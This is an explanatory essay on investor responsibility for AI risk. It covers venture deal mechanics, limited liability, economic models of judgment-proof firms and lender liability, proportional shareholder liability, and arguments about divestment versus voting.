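# Investor responsibilities for AI risk: voluntary charters and binding safety duties

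## How venture investors fund AI companies and what control they gain

Venture capital firms finance young private companies in exchange for part ownership. A firm raises a fund from outside backers, called limited partners, which are mostly institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. The limited partners leave the choice of companies to the general partners, who run the firm. The general partners spread the fund over a number of companies, called portfolio companies, and hope that a few will grow very large, since most of the rest will return little.

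AI companies received 61% of venture investment worldwide in 2025 (OECD, 2026). In the United States, their share reached 86% in the first half of 2026, or $355.9 billion out of $412.7 billion, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Investors often gain some say in what these companies do, but if a company's AI hurts somebody, they rarely owe anything beyond the money they have already invested. Whether that should change depends partly on what investors can find out and what they can insist on, and both vary a good deal between the first meeting and the sale of the shares.

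### One investment from start to finish

A pension fund considering a $50 million commitment to a venture firm's fund can ask, before it signs, what kinds of company the firm will buy into. It can also negotiate a side letter, a private agreement that might, for example, keep its money out of weapons makers. Once it has signed, it pays when the firm calls for the money, and it reads the firm's reports. It can then influence the firm mainly by refusing to invest in its next fund, which is a weak threat against the most popular firms. NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture firms, counted 585 new funds in 2025, and ten of them raised a third of the money. A backer that badly wants a place in one of those ten is in no position to set conditions.

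The venture firm then looks for companies. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people at venture firms that make heavy use of AI tools. One firm's software narrows about a thousand leads a week to a few dozen, and another firm estimated that only the top 5 to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. The firm then carries out due diligence, the checks an investor makes before it buys, on the companies that remain. It has the most freedom to ask questions at this stage, because it has not yet paid and the company wants the money. It can read contracts, call customers, have an engineer examine the product closely and ask for safety test results. In ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*, Paul Fehlinger of the Project Liberty Institute lists what a check on an AI company might now cover, including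 where the model came from, how the company handles data, how far the system acts on its own and who oversees it.

What the firm does with the answers depends on what it is trying to price. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. The X is the investor's own return. A chatbot that harms its users therefore lowers the value only so far as the harm comes back to the company as a lawsuit, a fine or lost custom. A loss that stays with the victims leaves the sum where it was, unless somebody deliberately puts it in. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also argue that λ is low during AI booms, so that investors put up with a wider spread. And there may be little time for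 any of this: the people Hellmann and colleagues interviewed said that slower firms now miss fast-moving deals. They are early adopters and no cross-section of the industry, but the pressure they describe bears directly on how much checking a firm can do.

If the firm still wants to invest, it offers a term sheet, a summary of the deal that is mostly non-binding until lawyers turn it into contracts. Many American deals start from templates that NVCA publishes. An MIT guide for founders covers the seven parts of the model term sheet: offering terms, charter, stock purchase agreement, investors' rights agreement, right of first refusal and co-sale agreement, voting agreement, and other matters. None of these headings is about harm to outsiders, but a safety clause could go into the charter as a veto, or into the investors' rights agreement as a promise by the company. NVCA warns that each of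 its *Model Legal Documents* is only a starting point, and the set already contains some rules of conduct, including several human resources policies that Mosier mentions in a law firm's summary of the forms.

The fund then pays and receives its shares. These are usually preferred shares, which rank ahead of the founders' ordinary shares when the proceeds of a sale are divided. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, investors usually also get contractual rights to annual accounts within 90 to 120 days, quarterly accounts within 45 days, budgets, and a table of who owns what. They can also make reasonable requests for further information. Larger holders can inspect the books and premises during business hours and send a non-voting observer to board meetings. These rights serve a financial purpose. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, explains that investors want the information to judge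 how their investment is doing and offer guidance.

An investor could still use a general request to obtain safety test results. But NVCA revised its form in October 2025 to make clear that a company need not create new information for its investors. Under that wording, an investor can ask for an existing test report but cannot make the company run a test. The revision also gave companies wider grounds for excluding observers where there is a risk of competitive harm or a conflict of interest.

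Investors can also block some company decisions through protective provisions, which are contract terms that give them a veto. VCBeast, a vendor's guide for founders, lists the standard vetoes as those over issuing new shares, taking on debt and selling the company. Under a related set of terms, the director whom the preferred shareholders choose must approve large borrowings, strategic partnerships or a change in the company's main business. In 2020 NVCA added issuing cryptocurrency to the decisions that need preferred shareholders' approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *Venture Capital Financing Update*. A veto over the release of a dangerous model would be no more unusual to draft. But vetoes only let investors stop decisions, so an investor with every standard veto could prevent the sale of the company and still have no way to order it to hire a safety team.

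Many venture funds have a written right to influence how the companies they invest in are managed, for reasons unrelated to safety. Strictly Business Law Blog's *Venture Capital Term Sheet Negotiation* (2014) explains why funds ask companies for this right in a "management rights letter". Many limited partners are pension plans, and a venture fund that takes their money can fall under the strict American law on pension assets. One way for the fund to avoid this is to hold a contractual right to take a substantial part in, or substantially influence, the management of the companies it invests in.

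An investment may also bring a board seat, usually for the investor that leads the funding round. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve budgets and see far more than the quarterly accounts, but a single director has only one vote and must persuade the others. In a short literature review, Adekoya (2025) lists Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, on the boards of four AI start-ups, including the French model developer Mistral AI.

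Investors get their next chance to influence a company when it needs more money. Venture funds invest in stages, and a growing company often raises another round within a year or two. Existing investors usually have the right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage. If they decline, they can discourage outside investors, who know less about the company. This does less harm to a company that has other investors ready to fund it.

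Finally, the fund sells its stake to another company, to another investor or through a stock market listing (an initial public offering, or IPO). Companies that listed in 2025 did so a median of 7.85 years after their first venture round, the longest NVCA has recorded. The fund's contractual rights typically end when the company is listed or sold. After selling, the fund keeps its gain and has no further say in the company, whatever the product does later.

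### A large stake in a start-up and a small stake in a frontier developer

How much of this control an investor has depends on the size of the company. In the first half of 2026, the median American Series A round, typically a start-up's first large one, raised $19.4 million, and the median company was worth $64 million before the investment. At those medians, the new investors would own about 23% of the company. The lead investor will probably have a board seat and one or two veto rights, and the founders will listen to it.

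An investor can put billions of dollars into a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, and still own very little of it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reported in October that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American investment firm Coatue would put up to $30 billion into OpenAI. In November, Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gave the smaller sum in its headline. Eleven billion dollars is more than five hundred times the median Series A round, but at that valuation it buys roughly 0.9% of the company. Such an investor may negotiate special rights, but it has no large block of votes to bargain with, and the company may be able to raise the money elsewhere.

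The money behind frontier developers also comes from different investors. Companies that invested from their own balance sheets took part in only 21.1% of American venture deals in the first half of 2026, but those deals made up 82.6% of the total value. The second figure counts the whole of every round that a corporate investor joined, not just the corporate investor's share. In 2025, deals that included hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds, corporations and other "nontraditional" investors made up 83% of the market by value, according to NVCA's yearbook announcement. Those investors themselves put in an estimated $80 billion to $100 billion or more, out of $320 billion. Even the lower estimate is a quarter of the market, and that money goes mostly to the biggest rounds.

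Some of these investors have leverage over the company that venture funds lack. A cloud computing firm may invest billions in an AI developer, which then commits much of the money to renting that firm's computers. NVCA cites industry estimates that up to 30% of AI deal value involves some such arrangement. The cloud firm is then both a shareholder and the supplier of computing power the developer cannot work without. Sovereign funds answer to governments, which may want jobs, technology or strategic advantage as much as a return.

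Public shareholders are the newest group of investors. The developer xAI merged into SpaceX early in 2026, and SpaceX then listed at a valuation of $1.7 trillion and raised $75 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to list. Public shareholders can read published accounts, vote at the annual meeting and sell their shares quickly, but they do not get inspection rights or a veto over new debt.

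Funding is extremely concentrated. Five companies took $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the first-quarter *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), and that sum is nearly half of everything American start-ups raised in the first half of the year. Later figures for AI's share of funding are a little lower but still high. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, puts it at 82.7% of American deal value over the first nine months, and International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) puts it at 64% worldwide for the third quarter. A duty that applied only to venture capital firms would cover the investors with real control over small start-ups but miss much of the money behind the models that worry people most.

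### Limited liability and the duties of directors

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts or damages. Suppose a venture fund pays $20 million for a stake in a start-up, and the start-up's AI causes $500 million of harm. A court orders the company to pay, but it has only $60 million in assets and insurance, so the victims bear at least $440 million of the loss. The fund's shares become worthless, but it loses only the $20 million it paid. If the product had succeeded and the stake had risen fiftyfold, the stake would have been worth $1 billion. Limited liability also protects the venture fund's own investors, such as pension funds, which can lose only what they committed.

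Courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners liable for the company's debts, mostly where an owner has treated the company's money as its own or used the company to commit fraud. An investor is also liable for wrongs it commits itself, but buying shares, voting them and giving advice do not normally count as wrongs.

A board seat changes this less than one might expect. In Delaware, where most American start-ups incorporate, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A partner whom a venture fund puts on a board owes the same duties, even when the fund would prefer something else. These duties can extend to safety, because a director who ignores a danger central to the business may be failing the company. But the duty is still owed to the company, so shareholders can sue on its behalf and any damages go to it.

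A duty to outsiders is owed to the people who might get hurt, and it lets them sue. Ordinary accident law imposes this duty on a company when its carelessness injures someone, but not on shareholders merely because they own shares. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a Delaware form whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. An injured stranger still cannot sue those directors for getting the balance wrong.

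### A scale of safety duties

A safety duty would oblige investors to check, monitor, reduce or pay for the risks that a funded company's AI creates for others. For most investors, this would be new. Proposals differ widely in how much they demand, and the possible duties are listed below from weakest to strongest.

| Duty | What the investor has to do | What it could use today |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclose a policy | Publish how it deals with AI risk when it invests | Needs nothing from the company |
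| 2. Carry out due diligence | Check a company's AI for danger to others before buying | Its freedom to ask questions before it pays |
| 3. Write safety terms into contracts | Make tests, incident reports or limits on release a condition of the money | Protective provisions and company promises |
| 4. Monitor and report | Follow the company's conduct afterwards and tell a regulator, its backers or the public | Information and inspection rights, a board seat |
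| 5. Pay for harm | Cover some of what the company cannot pay its victims | Nothing; limited liability stands in the way |
| 6. Refuse to fund | Stay out, or decline the next round, when the risk is too high | Full freedom before buying; afterwards, only over new money |

The law could require any or all of the six, or investors could commit to them voluntarily in an investor charter, a public document that sets standards for the companies they fund.

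The investor that leads a Series A round could manage the first four with powers it already has or can bargain for. The holder of 0.9% of OpenAI can publish a policy and decline to invest, but for anything between those two it depends on what the company will agree to. Confidentiality limits how both investors can use what they learn from monitoring. Investors normally receive company information in confidence, and directors must keep board information confidential, so an investor that wanted to warn a regulator would often need a new contract term or a law that permits it.

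Refusing to fund comes last here because the other five leave the investor free to go ahead with the deal. The order at the top is debatable, though, because paying for harm could cost an investor many times its stake, while refusing to fund costs it only the profit it might have made.

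## Arguments for and against making investors responsible

Most of the economic argument for a safety duty starts from the fact that a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay but the victims cannot collect. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects a company's incentives. Later writers have asked whether making the company's financiers pay would correct those incentives.

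### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Suppose a start-up can spend $0.5 million on testing that would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 2% to 1%. On average the testing prevents $1 million of harm, twice what it costs. But the company is worth only $10 million, so that is the most it could lose in an accident, and the testing saves it an average of only $0.1 million (1% of $10 million). If it considers only money, it will not test. An investor liable for the full harm would want the testing done, because it would save the investor $1 million on average.

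Shavell put this generally. If x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care and L the loss, society does best by keeping

x + p(x) · L

as low as possible. A company with assets y, smaller than L, has a financial reason only to keep x + p(x) · y low. With very few assets it takes no care at all, and as its assets grow it takes more. It will also launch products that it should not. Without testing, the start-up's own expected loss is 2% of $10 million, so it gains from any product that will earn it more than $0.2 million. For society the product has to be worth at least $1.5 million: $0.5 million for the testing and $1 million for the harm that testing does not prevent.

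How much this matters depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, as the start-up example illustrates. Under strict liability, testing saves the company 1% of its assets, so the test is worth its cost only if the company has more than $50 million. Under negligence, testing removes the liability and saves 2% of its assets, so the threshold falls to $25 million. A company with $30 million would therefore test only under negligence, and the start-up, with $10 million, would not test under either rule.

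American courts will probably stay with negligence for AI. Law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Negligence makes the problem milder, but only for precautions that a court can name. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that judges in negligence cases ask whether the developer took the established precautions, but seldom ask whether it should have released the system at all.

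Weil is more worried about harm on a scale that no developer could pay for. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and beyond that point the developer has no financial reason to prevent further harm. Weil proposes strict liability plus punitive damages for near misses, smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The amount of harm that punitive damages can cover depends on how often near misses happen. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, they can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, compared with ten times that sum if there are only ten. Weil would collect all these damages from the developer, so a company with little money would escape most of the punitive damages too.

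Compulsory insurance is a more familiar answer, and most American states already require it of car owners. The start-up would not buy full cover by choice, because a fair premium for $100 million of cover would be $2 million without testing, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the company would never bear. If the law required the cover and the insurer could see whether the company tested, testing would halve the premium, so the company would test. If the insurer could not see this, the premium would be the same either way, and a fully insured company would have no financial reason to be careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise concluded that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot.

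In the 1986 article, Shavell also considered extending liability to others connected with the company, such as shareholders. This reduces risk to the extent that they have their own money at stake and can control what the company does. The lead investor in a start-up's Series A round may well meet both conditions, but an investor who holds 0.9% of a frontier developer has money at stake and very little control.

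### How a liable financier can make accidents more common

*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) presents a model in which making a rich financier liable too can increase the number of accidents, even though this seems like a clear improvement.

Take the same test and the same possible harm, but an owner with $50.3 million to lose. Testing saves the owner 1% of that, or $0.503 million, which just exceeds the cost, so the owner tests. Now let the law make the financier liable for $50 million of the harm. At a 1% chance of an accident this costs the financier $0.5 million on average, and the financier adds roughly that much to the price of the money. The owner can pay the charge only if there is no accident, because an accident takes everything. The owner therefore has $49.8 million to lose instead of $50.3 million. Testing now saves $0.498 million, slightly less than it costs,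 and the owner stops. The chance of an accident goes back to 2%. (A financier who foresees this will charge about $1 million, and the owner then has even less to lose.)

Victims can now collect the full $100 million from the owner and the financier together, instead of about half of it, but there will be twice as many accidents.

In this example, only owners with between $50 million and about $50.5 million change their behaviour. An owner with $10 million would not test in either case, and one with $200 million would test in both. But in Pitchford's model owners can vary their care by degrees, so anyone with less to lose takes slightly less care. The charge also grows with the harm. A financier facing a 1% chance of owing $2 billion would need about $20 million to cover it, which would take a lot out of most founders' gains.

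This result follows from several assumptions. The financier cannot see how careful the owner is, so it cannot offer a lower charge in return for care. The owner loses everything in an accident anyway, so a contract cannot impose a harsher penalty. The financier also passes on the cost of its liability. In a reply to critics, also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (2001) accepted that the effect weakens when there are deep pockets or when the creditor has bargaining power. That makes sense because a financier with a comfortable profit can afford to leave the owner a bigger reward for avoiding accidents, and liability gives it a reason to. Investors in the most sought-after AI companies often lack that bargaining power because the founders can choose among them.

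In Pitchford's model, accidents are rarest under partial liability for financiers, when the owner and the financier together owe about as much as the owner has to lose. Requiring owners to put enough of their own money into the company would have the same effect on safety.

Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, object that Pitchford treats the owner's wealth as fixed. A liable lender could look for richer owners, and if it found one who could cover the cost of an accident, the perverse result would disappear. This objection is fair for chemical plants but weaker for start-ups, whose founders often have little besides their shares.

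In their own model, a company with no money of its own needs finance from a bank in two periods. It can take safety measures in the first period to make a ruinous accident in the second less likely. When the bank can see both the company's profits and its safety measures, making the bank fully liable gives the best result for both safety and lending. In the example above, the financier would require the testing in the contract. The testing costs $0.5 million and saves the owner and the financier about $1 million in total, so both can gain.

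When the bank can see the safety measures but not the profits, full liability makes it lend too little, and partial liability works better. The hardest case is when the bank can see the profits but not the safety measures, so it has to reward the company for avoiding accidents. Even a fully liable bank will offer that reward less often than is best for society, and it will turn away some worthwhile projects. For those cases, Boyer and Laffont suggest combining partial liability with a subsidy to the lender.

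Both models are about lenders. A venture fund takes shares, so it would charge for its liability by demanding a larger stake for the same money, which also leaves the founder with less to lose. But how much the financier can see matters for venture funds too. A fund usually sees less after it invests, which is a reason to introduce duties to check and monitor companies before a duty to pay for harm, or at least at the same time.

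### Shareholder liability in proportion to shares

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposed ending limited liability for torts, which are legal wrongs such as injuring a stranger. Shareholders would owe the damages the company could not pay, in proportion to their shares. In the earlier example, the start-up could not pay $440 million of the harm its AI had caused. A fund with 20% of the shares would owe $88 million, and someone with one-millionth of the shares would owe $440.

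Under the proportional rule, what each shareholder owes does not depend on what the others can pay. This answers an old objection to shareholder liability, which is that joint and several liability lets victims collect the whole sum from any one shareholder. Someone who had invested a few hundred dollars could then owe billions, and shareholders would have to monitor one another's wealth.

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability leads companies to spend too little on precautions and draws too much money into dangerous industries. It also allows owners to take their money out before the harm comes to light. State laws commonly let victims pursue the former shareholders of a dissolved company for only three to five years, and some hazards take much longer to appear. Insurance does not cover the shortfall. In 1990 an underwriter at Aetna told them that about a third of its ordinary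 business policies had a limit of around $300,000 per accident, a third around $500,000 and a third around $1 million. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for debts to banks and suppliers, who can set their own terms, but not for harm to strangers, who had no chance to bargain.

Hansmann and Kraakman were careful not to overstate what they had proved, because the choice depends on facts that are hard to measure. They concluded that defenders of limited liability now had to justify it. Janet Cooper Alexander and Joseph Grundfest tried to do so. Alexander raised difficulties of court procedure, and Grundfest argued that shares in risky companies would pass to owners in countries that do not enforce the liability. *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* is Hansmann and Kraakman's response to them.

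In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) tries to answer both objections and lists AI among the technologies that make the question urgent. Collecting from every shareholder of a large company could take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, so LoPucki would make only those who control the company liable. Whoever controlled it at the time of the wrongful act would pay, even if they sold their stake before the harm appeared.

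Liability based on control would probably not reach most venture firms. A fund with 23% of the shares and one board seat does not usually control a start-up by itself, so the liability would fall on parent companies and on founders with a majority of the votes. It could also discourage oversight, because a venture firm worried about counting as a controller could give up its board seat and vetoes, leaving the company with one fewer person in a position to object. Boyer and Laffont describe the same problem in American pollution law, under which a bank that supervised a borrower closely could lose its protection from clean-up costs. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule avoids this problem because a shareholder owes the same amount whether or not it gets involved in the company.

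Another problem, as its proponents acknowledge, is that unlimited liability lets victims collect only until the shareholder itself is bankrupt, and the shareholder here is usually a fund. If the fund owes $88 million and has $30 million left, the victims lose the other $58 million unless the law also lets them collect from the fund's limited partners. That would make a pension fund that invested as a limited partner liable for companies it had no part in choosing.

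### Why venture investors favour risk

Shavell's argument for extending liability assumes that liable investors would use their influence to make the company safer. At present, venture funds often have reason to use their influence in ways that make it less safe.

Suppose a start-up can follow a cautious plan, with a 50% chance of making it worth $300 million, or a bold one, with a 5% chance of making it worth $4 billion. If either plan fails, the company is worth nothing. The bold plan is worth more on average, $200 million against $150 million, and a fund with thirty such companies can accept the risk. The founder has only one company and may well prefer the cautious plan, since the bold one has a 95% chance of leaving them with nothing. If the bold plan also has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm to outsiders, the average cost of that harm is $100 million, which makes the cautious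 plan better by $50 million when everybody is counted. The fund still prefers the bold plan because it doesn't have to pay for the harm.

In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) build a theory of venture capital on this difference. A fund's success depends on one or two companies that return at least ten times the investment, so it wants all its founders to aim for returns that large. To persuade reluctant founders, the fund offers them private benefits. They may sell some of their shares early if the company grows, keep their jobs when it struggles and get a soft landing if it fails. Employees and outsiders have no part in this bargain, and nobody compensates them for the extra risk.

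Preferred shares can encourage founders to gamble on a huge success, because they make a modest one worth little to them. Suppose a fund pays $20 million for a quarter of a company, with the right to take its money back first if the sale price is low. If the company sells for $24 million, the fund takes $20 million and the founders get $4 million, instead of the $18 million they would have received if the fund held ordinary shares. If the company sells for $1 billion, the founders get $750 million.

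Scholars traditionally thought that venture investors monitor and restrain founders. In *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that venture capitalists instead skip monitoring, tolerate self-dealing and push managers to take risks. Their evidence is a formal model, some trends that fit it, and famous scandals including Uber, WeWork and FTX. One trend is that the share of venture-backed companies that list with extra votes for some shareholders, often the founders, has risen from under 10% in the 1990s and 2000s to around 30%. This evidence is convincing that funds can profit by encouraging risk-taking, but weaker on how often they do so, since competition for good founders could also explain why investors have become more deferential.

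If the theory is right, it supports making investors pay, because a fund that bears part of the $10 billion will find the bold plan less attractive. It also gives a reason to doubt voluntary promises of restraint from investors whose returns depend on extreme successes. But investors may lack the control that some duties would rely on. At least one prominent firm, Founders Fund, has ruled out replacing a founder with an outside chief executive, and a fund that makes such a promise gives up its strongest means of influencing a company.

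### Whether investors know enough

Many people in venture capital could not tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one. Even Moreira Tomei and colleagues, who want investors to examine AI risk, warn that hype can lead investors to misjudge the risks to their own money.

Some of this ignorance is a choice, because a fund that will never have to pay for harm to strangers gains little by hiring an outside laboratory to test a model. Liability could make the fee worthwhile, but it is less clear whether the fund would learn enough from the tests. Shavell observed that an insurer can cheaply check whether a business has installed a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well a power company trains the operators of its nuclear plant. Similarly, an investor in AI can confirm that a company ran certain tests and has somebody watching for incidents, but will find it much harder to judge whether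 those tests would have caught the danger that matters. The developer of a frontier model may not know either, because, as Weil stresses, making such systems safe is an unsolved technical problem.

Investor checks are therefore likely to do the most good where precautions are well understood and leave a record, as in ordinary security work or protecting children who use chatbots. Making investors liable for dangers that no expert can yet measure would be closer to Pitchford's model, in which a financier charges for a risk it cannot observe.

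### Where the money would go

Strict duties on some investors might lead risky companies to seek funding from others. James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman studied a similar effect in a model that Boyer and Laffont describe. Manufacturers sell a dangerous product through retailers, who must help pay for the harm when a manufacturer goes bankrupt. Wealthy retailers then pay extra to deal with wealthy manufacturers, who invest more in safety. Retailers with few assets buy cheaply from manufacturers who also have few, and their victims go uncompensated.

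For venture capital, this suggests that well-funded firms would charge more for dangerous projects or decline them, and the projects would go to funds with little money to seize. Funds routinely end up with little money because they pass their gains on to limited partners as they sell companies. A duty to pay would probably need to include compulsory insurance or a right to reclaim money the fund had already paid out.

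Extended liability can still be useful despite this kind of sorting. In Boyd and Ingberman's model, making retailers pay in proportion to what they bought works at least as well as holding only the manufacturer liable, if prices can depend on each retailer's wealth. Another argument for this proportional rule is that joint and several liability does not always do as well, because wealthy retailers then try to avoid any manufacturer that also supplies poor ones.

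Money and companies could also go abroad. Weil notes that a developer that relocated would still be liable to people it harmed in countries with strong liability laws, though victims might never collect if the developer had no assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. LoPucki proposes that the United States require controllers everywhere to accept the jurisdiction of its courts, bar those who do not pay from the American market, and impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that shield them. Exclusion would be a serious threat to a private fund because the American market is so valuable. The United States seems less likely to exclude an allied government's investment fund, and such funds now make some of the largest investments.

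### Start-ups and the position of Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues for protecting small companies in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, which sets out ten principles. The firm wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development mostly alone. Courts would presume that users are liable for what a system produces at their request, unless the developer is clearly at fault. Lawmakers would consider capping damages and setting a deadline for claims, counted from a product's release. If several parties caused a harm, each would pay only for its own part.

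Many of the arguments against liability and compliance rules deserve attention. A developer that could owe money for every misuse might block whole categories of legitimate questions, making its product less useful to everyone else. Audits and impact assessments cost a small company a much larger share of its budget than a large one. Many start-ups have no lawyer on staff, so even a weak lawsuit takes up the founders' time. a16z warns that harsh rules could produce a "liability cartel" in which only the richest companies could survive in court.

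The firm has an obvious interest, since it owns stakes in the companies it wants to protect, but it presents this as a point in its favour. It says that its funds last 10 to 20 years and would lose their value if the AI market collapsed after a public backlash. This argument has some merit, because investing in many AI companies does not protect a fund from a disaster that turns the public against all of them. The fund therefore has reason to fear the few harms large enough to cause such a backlash, but much less reason to worry about the rest. The guide does not discuss whether investors themselves should be liable.

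Some of the proposals would also worsen the problem Shavell described. If the law caps damages at $10 million, a rich company that could cause $100 million of harm has the same incentive to prevent it as a start-up worth only $10 million. The presumption against users has a similar weakness, since users usually have far less money than developers. Where each party pays only for its own share of the harm, the victim cannot recover the share owed by a bankrupt party.

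Hansmann and Kraakman agree that some small companies would close under unlimited liability because they could not buy enough insurance. They count this as an advantage, since these companies are "effectively being subsidized by their tort victims". Their argument is persuasive if the market prices the risk accurately, because a start-up whose product could do little harm would then pay little. But if insurers and investors cannot tell safe start-ups from dangerous ones, they will charge all of them for the average risk, and some good companies will fail along with the bad. Shavell warns of a related problem with requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of money. A chemical plant might be capable of causing millions of dollars of damage but cause only $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily have paid for the average harm.

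Lawsuits may also target the wrong investors. Strauss and Cable (2026), in *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era*, found that plaintiffs had sued about 25% of the active venture firms in their sample between roughly 2014 and mid-2025. The number of suits rose and fell with venture activity, and larger firms were more likely to be sued than small or new ones. Strauss and Cable think plaintiffs are often just looking for a defendant with money. They would limit liability to investors who actually control a start-up or take part in wrongdoing, because a broad duty to police companies would not suit a business that relies on many risky bets and limited monitoring.

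Their figures show that investors with money attract lawsuits, but not that the suits lack merit, because misconduct could also grow with the market. The argument from the business model also conflicts with Broughman and Wansley's view that limited monitoring and a taste for extreme risk are the problem. Still, a duty to take clear steps, such as making and recording certain checks, would give careful investors a better defence than a general duty to prevent harm.

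### Whether the developer is better placed

Lawyers often assign liability to the "least cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For most AI harms, this is unlikely to be the investor. Weil thinks frontier developers know their systems far better than any regulator, and the law professor Anat Lior told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to carry the main responsibility. Lior thinks the companies that host and deploy models may also deserve part of it.

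Investor liability can accommodate this if investors pay only after the company's own money runs out, as shareholders do under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule. A developer that can pay for its accidents then faces the same incentives as before.

Investor liability would therefore matter most for companies that are small compared with the harm they could do, and would add much less for a rich developer facing ordinary lawsuits. A developer worth $1.25 trillion on paper could pay for most accidents short of a disaster, but after a disaster it could not raise anything like that sum, because much of its value would be gone. Investors' money would help to some extent after a catastrophe, but Weil says that if the catastrophe is large enough, there may be no working court to collect it. Preventing harm on that scale requires rules that apply before a model is released, whoever would be liable afterwards.

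### Refusing money that others will supply

An investor can avoid all these complications by not investing, but the usual reply is that somebody else will provide the money. If a fund turns down a $20 million investment and other investors provide $18 million of it, the company ends up with $2 million less, and the new investors may care less about safety.

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare selling shares in a polluting company ("exit") with keeping them and voting on whether the company should clean up ("voice"). In their model, each company can be dirty and cause pollution damage, or pay a fixed cost to become clean. Some investors are entirely selfish, and others give a little weight to other people's welfare.

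In the model, voice, here meaning shareholder voting, works very well. If a company does $30 million of damage that it could prevent for $10 million, a shareholder with 0.1% of the shares would lose $10,000 from the cleanup, while society as a whole would gain $20 million. A shareholder who cares about others even 1% as much as about themselves would value that gain at $200,000 and vote to clean up. When most investors are like this, every company that ought to become clean does so.

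Exit is weaker than voting. When caring investors sell, the share price falls and selfish investors buy more, which offsets part of the pressure. Nobody sells, and nothing changes, unless the most caring investors would bear most of the clean-up cost themselves. Exit can also do harm by pushing a company into a clean-up that costs more than the damage from the pollution. It works better than voting only when most investors are selfish, because a vote then achieves nothing.

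These results may not carry over to start-ups. The shareholder in the example votes for safety partly because its own loss is tiny. A venture fund with 23% of the company would lose $2.3 million, and would vote the same way only if it gave others' interests more than a tenth of the weight it gave its own. In the model, shareholders also have a binding vote on a known harm. Venture investors can veto a few decisions and perhaps appoint one director, but founders often control the votes. People also disagree widely about how dangerous a given AI system is.

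Refusing to invest may have more effect in private markets. Broccardo and colleagues cite a review that found divestment had little or no lasting effect on the prices of publicly traded shares, but that exit can affect valuations and the cost of capital elsewhere. Anyone can buy a listed share in seconds, but a start-up with an unusual product may know only a few investors who understand it, and a refusal from one can alarm the others. A popular frontier developer with more offers of money than it needs, however, could probably replace nearly all the money an investor withheld.

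The objection that other investors will step in is a strong one against relying on individual restraint, but much weaker against a general legal duty. If one fund signs an investor charter and declines a deal, the next fund can take it on easier terms. A law that places the same duty on all investors requires the next fund to make the same checks, so the company gains nothing by going to it. Only investors beyond the reach of the law can still undercut the others.

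### Whether replaceable investors are still responsible

The arguments above all judge investors by the consequences of investing. Many people think it can be wrong to take part in a harm even if it would have happened anyway. A getaway driver, for example, is still guilty even if another driver was available. Or suppose ten funds together finance a dangerous company that could easily have replaced any one of them. Judged by consequences alone, none of the funds is responsible, even though together they provided all the money.

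People refused to profit from wrongdoing before modern finance existed. Broccardo and colleagues write that in 1758 the Quakers' Yearly Meeting in Philadelphia required its members to give up slaveholding. The Quakers acted on principle, without calculating how their withdrawal would affect slavery elsewhere. Historical work cited by Broccardo and colleagues found that the Quakers made a substantial financial sacrifice.

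AI investment is only partly like this. Slaveholding was wrong in itself, whereas most AI products are lawful, many are useful, and the harm at issue is a risk that may never come about. Broccardo and colleagues similarly argue that outright refusal suits products an investor thinks nobody should make, but that most investors who worry about carbon dioxide simply want companies to emit less. Someone who believes that building more capable AI is gravely wrong in itself has the Quakers' reason to stay out, even if others supply the money instead. For someone who wants it built more carefully, the moral question is more about what an investor knew and how it used its influence.

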